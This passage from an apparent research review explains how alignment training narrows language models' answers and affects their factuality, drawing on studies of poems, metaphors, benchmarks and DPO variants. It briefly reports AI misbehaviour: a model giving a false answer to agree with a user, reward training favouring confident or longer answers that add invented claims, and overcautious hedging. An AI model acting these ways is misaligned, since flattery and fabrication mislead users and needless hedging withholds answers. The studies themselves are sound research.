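In rock-paper-scissors, the aligned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

These tests are good evidence that alignment makes a model more predictable, but weak evidence about imagination, because a program that ignored the game and moved at random would beat every model in the table. The opponent could also read the model's probabilities, which a human opponent can't do. An assistant that needs a random number can get one by running a line of code.

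### What people thought of the poems

The poetry test is closer to what most people mean by creativity. West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems on everyday topics. They took five poems from each of three models on each of coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People then compared random pairs of poems on the same topic, with separate comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. From these, the researchers worked out which of the 15 poems on each topic won on each measure.

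| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic. If all 15 poems had been equally likely to win, that would have happened about once in 81 tries. One of the base model's coffee poems begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one of Tulu's begins "Rich aroma fills the air".

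The raters recognized the originality but didn't especially like it. Their overall preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. RLHF and DPO often train on such preferences, so they may well reward pleasant verse but not originality.

The contest design helped the base model in two ways. It counted only the best poem in each set, which favors base models because their output is uneven. The base model's typical poem ranked between tenth and eleventh out of 15 on preference, the worst of the three models. The researchers also kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length from each model, so failed attempts didn't count against it. The study used only 720 comparisons and one family of models. It shows that a large base model can write more original short poems than its aligned versions, but not how often it does.

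### From twelve next steps to one

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured variety one token at a time. Its *branching factor* is the effective number of plausible next tokens, averaged over an answer. It uses the same formula as the effective number of ideas, with each next token's probability in place of an idea's share. If a model gives four tokens a 25% chance each, the factor is 4. If one token has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, the factor is about 1.2.

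They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that ranged from exam questions to news and stories. Alignment typically reduced the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of the base model's. The largest drops were at the start of the answer, where the factor fell in one case from 12 to 1.2. Those values don't hold for long, because the base model's branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on. If they did hold for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion plausible openings and the aligned model about six.

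The fall in branching factor from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response can overstate how much the two models differ in ideas. If an assistant opens every story with "Here's a story about", its branching factor at that point is close to 1, even though the stories may go on to differ completely. The base model's 12 options may also include beginnings that aren't answers at all, such as another exam question.

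Users often want a low branching factor. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) found that models trained to reason had even lower branching factors on exam questions than ordinary aligned models when the answers were cut to the same length. Each of those questions has one right answer, so variety is of little use.

### How often do assistants repeat themselves?

Most of the recent evidence on variety comes from studies that tested only aligned models. In *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), 20 models each answered 1,100 prompts ten times. Zhang and colleagues counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. In five tries at naming a gray filly, GPT-4o gave "Silver Mist" once, "Silvermist" twice, "Luna Cascade" once and "Luna Mist" once.

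The benchmark also has a usefulness score. It assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another. A repeated answer is worth nothing, and a new one is worth between 1 and 10 according to its quality. These are five of the results:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
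| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The scoring formula would give a model 2.2 for usefulness if it repeated the same perfect answer ten times, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained little from its later answers. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers but scored lower than GPT-4o because its answers were worse. The small Gemma model scored highest on usefulness. Zhang and colleagues sorted the answers with a trained classifier that made a fair number of mistakes. They report that it agreed with human labels 79% of the time in one place and 71% in another.

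For comparison, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts. Although they all worked or studied at the same institution, their answers were more varied than those Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro gave in eight separate tries. But when the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, their answers were about as varied as the researchers', and GPT-4o and Gemini beat the researchers on usefulness.

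These assistants could therefore produce a fair range of ideas, but they kept offering the same few to anyone who started a new conversation. That may not matter much to a single user who asks for ten ideas at once, but it matters more when thousands of people each ask for one.

### Do different assistants give the same answers?

Switching to another assistant may not produce more varied answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from every model tested to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and reports results for 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: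 Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

It is hard to say whether 0.8 is high. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

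In the original study, 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The models therefore do repeat ideas, but the comparison with unrelated answers made the repetition look much greater than it is.

Another of the original measurements also lacks a human baseline. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers from all 25 models and picked the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models. They would all come from one model if every model had its own distinct style, and from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what number 25 human writers would produce.

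#### Newer models and the river of time

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 more recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked for metaphors on 12 topics, with 50 answers per model for each topic. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, about the same as in the original study. The prompts were different, so this doesn't rule out a change, but there is no sign that newer assistants have become much more varied.

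The 15 newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their 750 answers. The 43 older models, given a slightly different prompt, did so in 90.2% of theirs. In the newer set, 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among the answers that gave just one, the river's share was 85% and the effective number of ideas was 1.86. Much of the variety in the newer models' answers therefore came from those with several metaphors, which only five of the 15 models gave often.

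However, time was the least varied of the 12 topics, measured by the average similarity of a model's own answers. People have also been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may simply reflect how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this with a small pilot that paid people online to write answers, but they abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

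None of this isolates the effect of alignment. Outsiders generally cannot access the base models of the leading commercial assistants, so direct comparisons still depend on older open models.

### Counting only usable answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in favor of aligned models in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025). They argue that variety has little value if the answers are poor, since random tokens are as varied as text can be. They compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on two tasks.

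For the programming task, each of 108 prompts described the form of the input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched. This task therefore needed no AI judge. In the second task, the models wrote stories for 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories' quality and similarity.

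The table gives the differences between aligned and base models as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation. A value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, and a positive number means the aligned models had more variety.

| Measure of variety | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only, ignoring quality | −1.53 | −3.60 |
| Adjusted for quality | +1.34 | +1.50 |

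Accounting for quality reverses the result on both tasks. The aligned models' stories also had a wider range of phrases than the base models' stories but were more alike in content.

Shypula and colleagues found that, among valid programs, those from models trained with RLHF or DPO were more repetitive than those from SFT models. The preference-trained models still did better overall because many more of their programs ran. The lighthouse example shows the same pattern, in which the aligned model produces fewer ideas but wastes fewer attempts.

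The size of the advantage depends on how the formula weighs quality against variety. For two stories, the score is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

so doubling the quality of every story quadruples the score. Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.3. Each pair scores 0.112. If an aligned model's stories have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.8, each pair scores 0.128. The aligned model wins even though its stories differ from one another less than a third as much.

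The quality ratings also came from an aligned model, GPT-4.1 mini. If its ratings favor pleasant writing as much as the poetry raters' did, some of the base models' more original stories will get lower scores.

The formula for programs treats a working program and a broken one as completely different. If 16 of a model's 32 programs crashed and the other 16 all did the same thing, the model would still score 0.52 out of 1. So some of the aligned models' lead may come from more of their programs running, which is a gain in quality that the score counts as variety.

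Someone who wants three good story ideas and has to read every answer will probably still find them sooner with an aligned model. A base model becomes more attractive when bad answers are easy to discard, for instance because a program can test them, or when the user wants one unusual idea and is willing to read many failures.

### Is a base model's variety invention or noise?

One way to tell whether varied answers reflect noise or different ideas is to ask each source the same question twice. If a person picks blue as the color for a word today and orange tomorrow, the choice is mostly noise, but if one person picks blue both times and another picks orange both times, they have different ideas.

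*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) applied this test to language models. In an earlier experiment, people had twice chosen the color they most associated with each of 199 words. Murthy and colleagues prompted each model to act as 150 different participants, sometimes by giving it a persona with an age, a hometown and a job. For each word, they compared the distance between one participant's two colors with the distance between different participants' colors. The score is the average gap between these distances, divided by √2.

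If different participants' answers are 40 units apart on the color scale and each participant's own answers are 10 apart, the score is about 21. If both distances are 40, the score is 0, however random the choices look. So adding noise to every answer doesn't by itself raise the score.

People scored 15.82, far higher than any model. Models trained on preferences scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts without this training, a difference of about 3% of the human score. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, helped very little. Changing the prompt helped more, but irrelevant or scrambled text helped more than personas did, so the gain may have little to do with simulating different people.

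Murthy and colleagues also asked which of two animals, or two politicians, was more similar to a third. From human answers, they estimated a 0.43 probability that people held more than one concept of the same animal, and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered this probability for the models by about 0.08 on average. Unlike people, the models did not disagree more about politicians than about animals.

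But the study provides little evidence about base models, because in four of the five pairs the "non-aligned" model had already been through instruction tuning. The exception was the base version of Llama 2, which Murthy and colleagues had to leave out because too many of its answers were invalid. All the models had 7 billion parameters, so a larger base model might have given more valid answers. The study does show that preference training can reduce real differences between simulated people, though this reduction is far smaller than the existing gap between the models and humans.

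Much of a base model's variety is noise, judging by the invalid color choices and the programs that don't run. But noise can't easily explain why people found the base model's poems the most original on all four topics. According to Shypula and colleagues' summary, Padmakumar and He also found that people wrote less varied essays with help from an RLHF-tuned model than with help from a base model. The writers could leave out suggestions that made no sense, so at least some of the extra variety was probably good enough to use.

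## Why does tuning narrow a model's answers, and at which stage?

Training on a reward narrows a model's answers because it turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. Human judges add to the effect by scoring familiar text higher. But much of the narrowing happens earlier, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The answers an aligned model gives most often were also often among its base model's most likely answers under certain prompts.

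### How a small lead in reward becomes a large lead in probability

As before, RLHF maximizes the average of reward − β × log(p/q) over the model's own answers, with p from the tuned model and q from the reference model. To find the best p, rewrite the reward as β × log(exp(reward/β)), which leaves its value unchanged. The two logarithms then combine into one:

−β × log(p / (q × exp(reward/β)))

The values of q × exp(reward/β) don't add up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution, g. The objective is then

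β × log Z − β × (average of log(p/g))

Tuning can't change Z, which depends only on the rewards and the reference model. The average of log(p/g) is the KL divergence of the tuned model from g. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The best tuned model therefore gives each answer the probability

p = q × exp(reward/β) / Z

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls this the "reward-tilted reference". DPO rests on the same formula, so the argument covers it too.

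Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four stories, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6.

| | Reward | Before tuning | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 1.0 | 25% | 30% | 78% |
| Story B | 0.8 | 25% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Story C | 0.8 | 25% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Story D | 0.6 | 25% | 20% | 1.4% |
| **Entropy** | | 2 bits | 1.99 bits | 1.05 bits |

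Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is, and four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits. At β = 1, the model's choices are almost as varied as before. At β = 0.1, it writes story A more than three-quarters of the time, and the effective number of stories falls from 4 to about 2.

OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. If training reached the optimum at that value, story A would get 99.99% of the probability. Yet on the scale of InstructGPT's reward model, a lead of 0.2 means that a person would prefer story A to story B only about 55% of the time.

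### Narrow targets by design

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this objective often has a narrow optimum, so even perfect training with unlimited compute would reduce variety. (*Mode collapse* is the usual term for a model that keeps giving a few of the many good answers.) They start from the ratio between two answers' probabilities, in which Z cancels:

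p₁/p₂ = (q₁/q₂) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, only their rewards matter. When β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward 0.1 higher makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

When two answers earn the same reward, as right answers usually do in RLVR, β doesn't affect their relative probability. If one method of solution was 15 times as common as another before training, it is still 15 times as common at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a narrow target because the rarer method stays rare. But the right answers are no less varied than the base model's, which favored the common method just as heavily.

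When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which difference matters more. Suppose one story is ten times as likely as another under the reference model, but has a reward of 0.8 against the other's 1.0. The tuned model is equally likely to produce either story when β is about 0.087. Above that value the common story is more likely, and below it the higher-reward story is. So a weaker penalty can make an unusual answer more likely relative to a common one, but only if the reward model scores the unusual answer higher.

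The KL penalty opposes the narrowing rather than causing it. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give one of the highest-scoring answers every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to narrow to the goal of maximizing average reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. This guarantee is weak because that probability can be tiny. With β at 0.02, story D keeps a probability of about two in a billion.

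Another common explanation is that reinforcement learning uses a mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says this means the model only has to put its probability on some high-reward region, not on all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition applies to models too simple to fit the target distribution, while a language model is flexible enough to fit several peaks. They show that either direction can have a varied or a narrow optimum, depending on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

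#### What happened in real training runs

In their simplest test on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random number, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was already more likely before training. The researchers then raised the reward for the rarer answer just enough to cancel its lower starting probability. With this change, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

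The ordinary runs narrowed more than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio. A low β probably explains part of this. Suppose 60% of the model's valid answers are initially 1. With β at 0.001, always answering 1 adds a KL penalty of only 0.0005, while one badly formatted answer in 1,000 lowers the average reward by 0.001. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that if a model can't avoid every error and also keep the original proportions, a small β pushes it toward a few safe answers.

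The effect was much weaker on ordinary chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen chat model on real users' requests, using a reward model to score its answers. The average number of distinct answers per test prompt was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, a difference well within the margin of error. The runs may have stopped far short of the optimum. The model had also already been through its developer's post-training, so it may have had less variety left to lose.

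### Judges prefer familiar text

Many stories or jokes are about equally good, and the formula predicts no narrowing among them if their rewards are also equal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human judges break such ties in favor of familiar text. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process.

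They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives to a text, and write the reward as

reward = quality + α × log q

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

p = q^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β) / Z

with a new total Z. Any positive α raises the reference probability to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers still more common. Suppose that two equally good metaphors start at 60% and 40%. Without the bias they would stay there. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the split becomes 69 to 31. If α is four times β, the power is 5 and the split is 88 to 12. A low β therefore magnifies the judges' taste for the familiar as well as real differences in quality.

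To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair matched on prompt and correctness rating, and calculated each answer's per-token likelihood under two large base models. Raters tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other (±0.07 for both).

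The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Some of the measured α may be a preference for quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and clear, relevant answers are easier to predict. The estimate also uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be put directly into the exponent. HelpSteer's raters judged how helpful an assistant was, not how good a poem was. The poetry contest described earlier fits the hypothesis better, because its raters' preferences followed pleasantness rather than originality.

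Replacing people with an AI judge may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI judges preferred text that they found easy to predict, whoever had written it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. This is evidence against a feedback loop in which each generation of tuned judges prefers blander text than the last.

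### The narrowing starts with SFT

Both explanations depend on a reward, which SFT doesn't use. If rewards were the whole cause, a model's answers would stay varied during SFT and narrow only afterwards.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed four open models through the stages of training. They took the 100 open-ended requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* study, sampled 50 answers to each from every version of each model, and calculated the average similarity of the answers' embeddings.

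| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3.1, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers are already strikingly alike after SFT and that later stages change little. The same requests tend to produce the most uniform answers at every stage, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99 from one stage to the next.

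The conclusion fits Olmo better than Tulu. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed answers to such requests and found a median similarity of about 0.7 even between answers with different ideas. By that standard, Tulu's answers after SFT were hardly more alike than answers with different ideas usually are, and most of the visible convergence came with DPO. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which need special prompts to answer at all, so it can't show how much SFT itself changed the answers.

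*Verbalized Sampling* fills that gap for one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu, and one task, continuing poems. It measures variety as one minus the average similarity between continuations. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT version 20.8% and the DPO version 10.8%. SFT accounts for 71% of the total drop in percentage points, but each stage removed roughly half of the variety present before it. Some of the base model's variety was surely incoherent text, so these figures overstate the harm done by SFT.

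SFT can narrow a model through its examples. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) distinguishes the meaning of a text from its wording. Pretraining text covers a wide range of topics, intents and story structures. If the SFT examples cover far fewer, a model that imitates them well picks up their narrower range along with their format. The source of the examples may also matter. Olmo's developers used other models to write SFT data, and this can introduce the phrases and ideas that an aligned model produces most often. Some of the narrowing that appears to come from SFT may therefore come from preference training of the model that wrote the examples.

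### Were the favorites already in the base model?

Fortier and colleagues propose instead that SFT mostly reveals preferences the base model already had. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 that showed how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 was about any of the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

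Learning the format was enough to make the model favor certain comparisons. When the researchers trained all of the model's weights, it compared time to a river in 57% of its answers and nostalgia to a photograph in 79%. They then added one example per topic to the training data. An example comparing time to a river raised the river's share to 90%. When the example compared time to a sandwich instead, the model never produced that comparison, even after more than ten passes over the training data.

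From this, Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one, though their other results don't quite support that. In another experiment, the model did pick up the sandwich once the data contained five to seven copies of the example, still less than 1% of the training set. Even a single odd example weakened the model's existing preferences. After training on the sandwich example, the river's share fell from 57% to 39%, and the favorite answer became less common on all five topics. It therefore seems too early to rule out that more varied SFT data could help.

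The researchers also got base models to each converge on one metaphor without further training. When the prompt was only the start of a sentence about a metaphor for time, the answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." added in front, the answer was a river in 87% of responses from Llama's base model, and a thief in 85% of responses from Olmo's and 76% from Qwen's.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. In one test, when the prompt contained three well-known metaphors, 99% of answers used a river or a thief. With three less conventional metaphors, that fell to 29%, and the remaining answers used 26 different comparisons. A base model can evidently continue the text either conventionally or inventively, and an assistant's cheerful opening triggers the conventional kind. It is harder to predict whether a model will favor the river or the thief. Olmo's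 smaller base model preferred the thief, but the sample answers from its tuned versions all use the river.

#### A seed for random numbers

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, looked for the same pattern in random choices, where they could list every possible answer. They gave 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a digit, to Olmo 2 and Tulu 3 models, and began each reply with one of 100 phrases. These ranged from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "tyty ur # is". They collected 2,000 valid answers for each combination.

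The base models' answers depended heavily on the phrase. One phrase led mostly to 7 and another to 1. After SFT, the phrase hardly mattered, and the answers resembled those the base model gave after one of the phrases. Samanta and colleagues call that earlier pattern the *seed*, as in a seed crystal. DPO and reinforcement learning then shifted probability toward the seed's most common answers. The share of these answers was finally about 43% higher than in the base model for Olmo and 28% higher for Tulu.

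The researchers found each seed by comparing all 100 base patterns with the SFT model's answers and taking the closest, so the study doesn't show that a developer could predict an aligned model's favorite number from the base model alone. Out of 100 patterns, one will often be fairly close by chance. A seed from Olmo's base model also matched Tulu's tuned behavior, but the researchers chose it by looking at Tulu's SFT answers. They list finding the seed before SFT as an open problem. The seed does predict the later stages, since DPO and reinforcement learning mostly stayed with answers that were already common in it. The exception was choosing a number from 1 to 500. For open-ended requests such as metaphors, the researchers found no seed using the 100 phrases.

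The two studies share an author, Peter West, and both support the idea that tuning selects from what the base model already contains. Tuning still contributes to the loss, because changing the prompt can give a different range of answers with a base model but does very little after SFT. A chat-style prompt also doesn't reproduce everything that tuning does. In Shapira and colleagues' game experiments, base models still predicted people's choices better than tuned models when both received the same chat template, so at least that difference lies in the models' weights.

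### How much blame does preference training deserve?

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes a study by Liu which found that SFT preserves variety and DPO reduces it, nearly the opposite of what Fortier and colleagues concluded. For between 40 and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the answers after alignment all had the same meaning. Many of those questions have one true answer, so agreement on them is weak evidence of lost creativity.

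Better evidence against preference training comes from comparisons with SFT models, which Kirk and colleagues made on summaries and Shypula and colleagues made on working programs. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that another study found tuned models get worse at making random draws with every stage of post-training, even though they can correctly describe the distribution they should be drawing from.

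These results are compatible with a large loss of variety during SFT, because most of them start from an SFT model and so measure only the effect of preference training. Most likely, SFT removes much of the base model's variety, including its noise, and makes the model answer in one style whatever the prompt. Preference training then narrows the answers further, by a little in Olmo 3 and by a lot in Tulu 3.

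It is hard to divide the narrowing more exactly among the stages, because a later stage can remove only the variety that earlier ones have left. RLVR changes almost nothing in the table above, but it comes last. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, without SFT or preference training first. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems at several points in the run. The solutions steadily became more alike in wording, logic and meaning, and for most problems they ended up in two to four groups of similarly structured solutions.

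The narrowing was strongest on problems the model had trained on. After training, it produced no more than two kinds of solution for about 45% of these, compared with 22% of unfamiliar problems. Reward training can thus narrow a model's answers without SFT, at least on mathematics, although Qwen's pretraining data may have included a good deal of assistant-style text.

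## Does tuning make models wrong more often, or only surer of themselves?

Tuning can do both, but the evidence for overconfidence is stronger. InstructGPT invented material about half as often as GPT-3, and GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF. But preference training has raised the rate of factual errors in several open models, mostly by a few percentage points. After tuning, the probabilities that models assign to their answers are a much worse guide to which answers are right.

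### Knowing, stating, declining and being calibrated

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. A model *knows* the answer if some suitable prompt reliably gets it to produce "Canberra". It may know the answer but not *state* it to this user. For example, a base model might write another quiz question instead, and an aligned model might answer "Sydney" because the user has just called Sydney the capital. A model can also *decline* by saying it doesn't know, which removes some wrong answers and usually some right ones too.

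A model is *calibrated* if, over many answers, 80% of those it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is 50% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated if half its answers are right, but it isn't very useful.

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the share of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

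*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of confidence: the probabilities a model gives to its tokens, the confidence it expresses in words, and behavior such as hedging or refusing. A model can do well on one and badly on another. Users normally see only the text, while most experiments on tuning use token probabilities.

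### What InstructGPT gained

OpenAI tested InstructGPT's truthfulness in two ways. On customers' *closed-domain* tasks, such as summarizing a supplied text, labelers marked whether the answer contained information that wasn't in the input. On TruthfulQA, people judged whether answers were both truthful and informative. OpenAI published these results when it released the model:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
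|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain answers with invented material | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Ouyang and colleagues report 21% for InstructGPT on the first measure, against 41% for GPT-3. By either figure, the full training cut invention by about half or more. But the final model invented material more than twice as often as the model trained with SFT alone, so the reinforcement learning stage undid part of the gain. On TruthfulQA, SFT left the score about the same, and the improvement came with reinforcement learning.

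The labelers' instructions may partly explain the extra fabrication. During training, OpenAI put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when the two conflicted. It told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on the labelers' earlier rankings could easily have scored a fuller summary above one that kept strictly to the text.

Length is another possible explanation. A single invented detail counts against an answer, so a model that writes more has more chances to include one. On a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model wrote very short or degenerate answers. If its answers to customers' tasks were also short, that partly explains its low rate of 7.8%.

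InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA doesn't depend much on the choice of questions. The test includes some questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, but InstructGPT's lead shrank by only a couple of points on the rest. The smallest InstructGPT, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When instructed to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at giving that answer instead of a false one. At least in that setting, part of its advantage came from declining to answer rather than from greater knowledge.

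InstructGPT could also be too cautious. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. GPT-3 answered that the cannonball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Whether preference training makes a model sound confident therefore depends on what the labelers reward.

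### Learning to assert unfamiliar facts

SFT trains a model to reproduce each example answer, whether or not the model already knows the facts in it. Suppose an answer names the founder of a small town, and the model didn't learn that name in pretraining. The model can only fit the example by memorizing it, and it may also learn, more generally, to give a plausible name whenever someone asks for one.

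In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it wrong more often. They first checked which facts the model could already produce, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it made more mistakes about things it had known before.

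In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in ordinary alignment training and found that this training often led models to state more false facts. One cause was SFT data containing material unfamiliar to the model. Lin and colleagues explain that this is a particular risk when people write the example answers, because people know things that the model doesn't.

Lin and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on more factual answers did not always produce a more factual model. Even a true answer can train a model to make claims that go beyond what it learned in pretraining.

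By this account, OpenAI's SFT data should also have done some harm, because contractors wrote the answers. The closed-domain test could hardly have detected it, since its prompts supply the facts. TruthfulQA does depend on a model's stored knowledge, but the 1.8-point drop after SFT is too small to be strong evidence.

### When judges prefer long and confident answers

The second cause in *FLAME* is the reward, because standard reward models tend to favor longer, more detailed answers, and every added detail can be false. For example, if an answer makes five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance of at least one error is 41%. With 20 independent claims at 95% each, it is 64%. So training could make a model's individual claims more accurate and still increase the share of its answers that contain an error.

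Judges may also reward a confident tone. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers a fluent sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra". Training on that preference with DPO would make the model more likely to give the false answer.

Their method, F-DPO, changes DPO in two ways. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, first labels every answer in the preference data as factual or not. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, the researchers swap them. The second change is to the training objective. DPO trains the model to increase the margin

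m = log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)

where answer 1 is the preferred one, and p and q are an answer's probabilities under the tuned and reference models. For pairs with one true and one false answer, F-DPO uses m − λ in place of m, with λ set to 100. The model then has to separate the two answers much further before the pair stops affecting the training. Pairs in which both answers are true, or both false, work as in ordinary DPO.

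The table gives the share of answers that the AI judge scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, which Chaduvula and colleagues call the hallucination rate.

| Model | Before | After plain DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
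| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

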